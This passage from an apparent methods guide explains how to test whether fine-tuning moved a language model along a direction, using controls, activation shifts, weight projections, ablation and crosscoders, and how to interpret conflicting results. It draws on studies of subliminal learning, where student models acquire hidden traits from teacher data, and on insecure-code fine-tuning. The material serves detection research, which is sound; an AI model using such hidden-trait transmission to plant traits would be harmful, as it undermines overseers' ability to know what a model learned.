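6. **Train a crosscoder.** This is worthwhile if the movement is still unexplained, or if it combines several changes that the experimenter needs to separate.

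| Step | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Base weights and matched training data | One fine-tune per seed |
| Activation shift | Activations of both models | Forward passes on a few hundred texts |
| Weight projection | Both sets of weights, or just the adapter for LoRA | A few matrix products |
| Removal | Ability to change activations during generation | At least 800 answers per condition, plus a judge |
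| Crosscoder | Activations of both models | About 200 million tokens through both models, plus training |

The controls can take more compute than all the measurements before the crosscoder. Drake and Eberstadt trained their 32B LoRA models on a single GB10 GPU, but full fine-tuning took eight H100s. Smaller models need much less compute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* estimates that all its experiments would take ten hours on four H100s.

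Someone with a released model's weights but not its training data can't build a closely matched control. A partial substitute is to rank $v$ among many other meaningful directions in the same weight update, as Amjith and colleagues did with English words. Their ranking worked almost as well without a neutral student as with one, but ranking alone can't show whether the model has a hidden trait. None of these tests works on a model available only through a text interface.

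### When the tests disagree

The tests measure different things, so a disagreement often points to a specific cause. Checking first that both results lie outside the control range is a good way to rule out a faulty measurement.

| Disagreement | Likeliest causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine, but ablation has no effect | Another route produces the behaviour, or the movement is a by-product | Add the measured movement to the base model |
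| Low cosine, but ablation has a strong effect | The base model already had the component, or the shift is large elsewhere or limited to a few prompts | Restore the base model's component |
| Enriched weights, but no activation shift | Ordinary training enriches $v$ too, or the probe text doesn't trigger the change | Compare with control weights, then record inputs on wider text |
| Matching crosscoder latent, but a near-zero mean shift | Training left the latent alone, or the latent is rarely active | Measure the shift where the latent is active |

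**If the cosine is high but ablation has no effect**, the experimenter should add the measured projection, $p\,\hat v$, to the base model at the same layer. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the movement is probably too small to cause it or irrelevant to it, as in the students that learned random vectors. If the behaviour does appear, the movement is enough to cause it, but the fine-tuned model has another way to produce it. The experimenter should then ablate $v$ together with the rest of the mean shift and check that later layers don't restore either.

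**Low cosine, strong ablation effect.** Restoration distinguishes the main explanations. If it leaves the behaviour unchanged, the fine-tuned model relies on a component that the base model already had, as in the top-up case. If it stops the behaviour, fine-tuning did change the component along $v$, and the cosine is low either because the model moved further in other directions or because the average includes prompts where nothing changed. Plotting the projection for each prompt distinguishes these two causes.

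A low cosine alongside strong behaviour can also mean that $v$ is the wrong vector. Hadley and Gultepe trained students from teachers with a system prompt about loving cats, and these students preferred cats about as much as the steered teachers' students did, or more. But the cosine between their shift and the cat vector didn't peak at any layer. Training a single steering vector on the same data also failed to transfer the preference. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that students of prompted teachers, unlike students of steered teachers, don't imitate a steering vector.

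*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about prompted students, but it used a different vector. Its $v$ was the change that the system prompt caused while the model processed number prompts. Hadley and Gultepe's $v$ was the activation on a request to talk about cats, minus the average over 55 animals. A student could easily match the first vector and not the second. The steering tests also differed. The first study's Qwen settings add the vector at every layer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe trained a vector at one layer. Measuring the same student against both vectors would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of $v$.

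**Enriched weights, no activation shift.** Full fine-tuning of the instruct checkpoint on insecure code came close to this pattern, but the enrichment needs no special explanation because it was about the same in the secure-code control. If it had been well above the control's, the next step would have been to record the inputs $z$ to each writing matrix, on both the training data and varied text, and look for inputs where $v^\top \Delta W z$ is large.

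Fine-tuning can also leave a clear trace in the weights without visibly changing behaviour. Amjith and colleagues used their students as the text encoder of an image generator. The colour students' weights ranked the right colour first in 14 of 15 cases, but the generator produced that colour at most 0.8 percentage points more often. The students' activations had also shifted, but the shift was spread over every token, while the generator takes an object's colour mainly from the token for its noun. So a behaviour may be missing because of the task used to look for it, and trying another task takes less work than searching for another mechanism.

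**Matching latent, near-zero mean shift.** If the latent's two decoder vectors are nearly identical, the crosscoder has found a direction that both models use, and there may be no movement to explain. If the fine-tuned model's vector has a larger component along $v$, the latent may be rare. Suppose that component is 0.5 larger and the latent is active on 2% of tokens with a strength of 10. The latent then moves those tokens by 5 units but adds only 0.1 units to the mean, far below the control spread of 1.2 in the running example. Averaging the shift over only the active tokens, in both the fine-tuned model and the controls, would reveal the movement.
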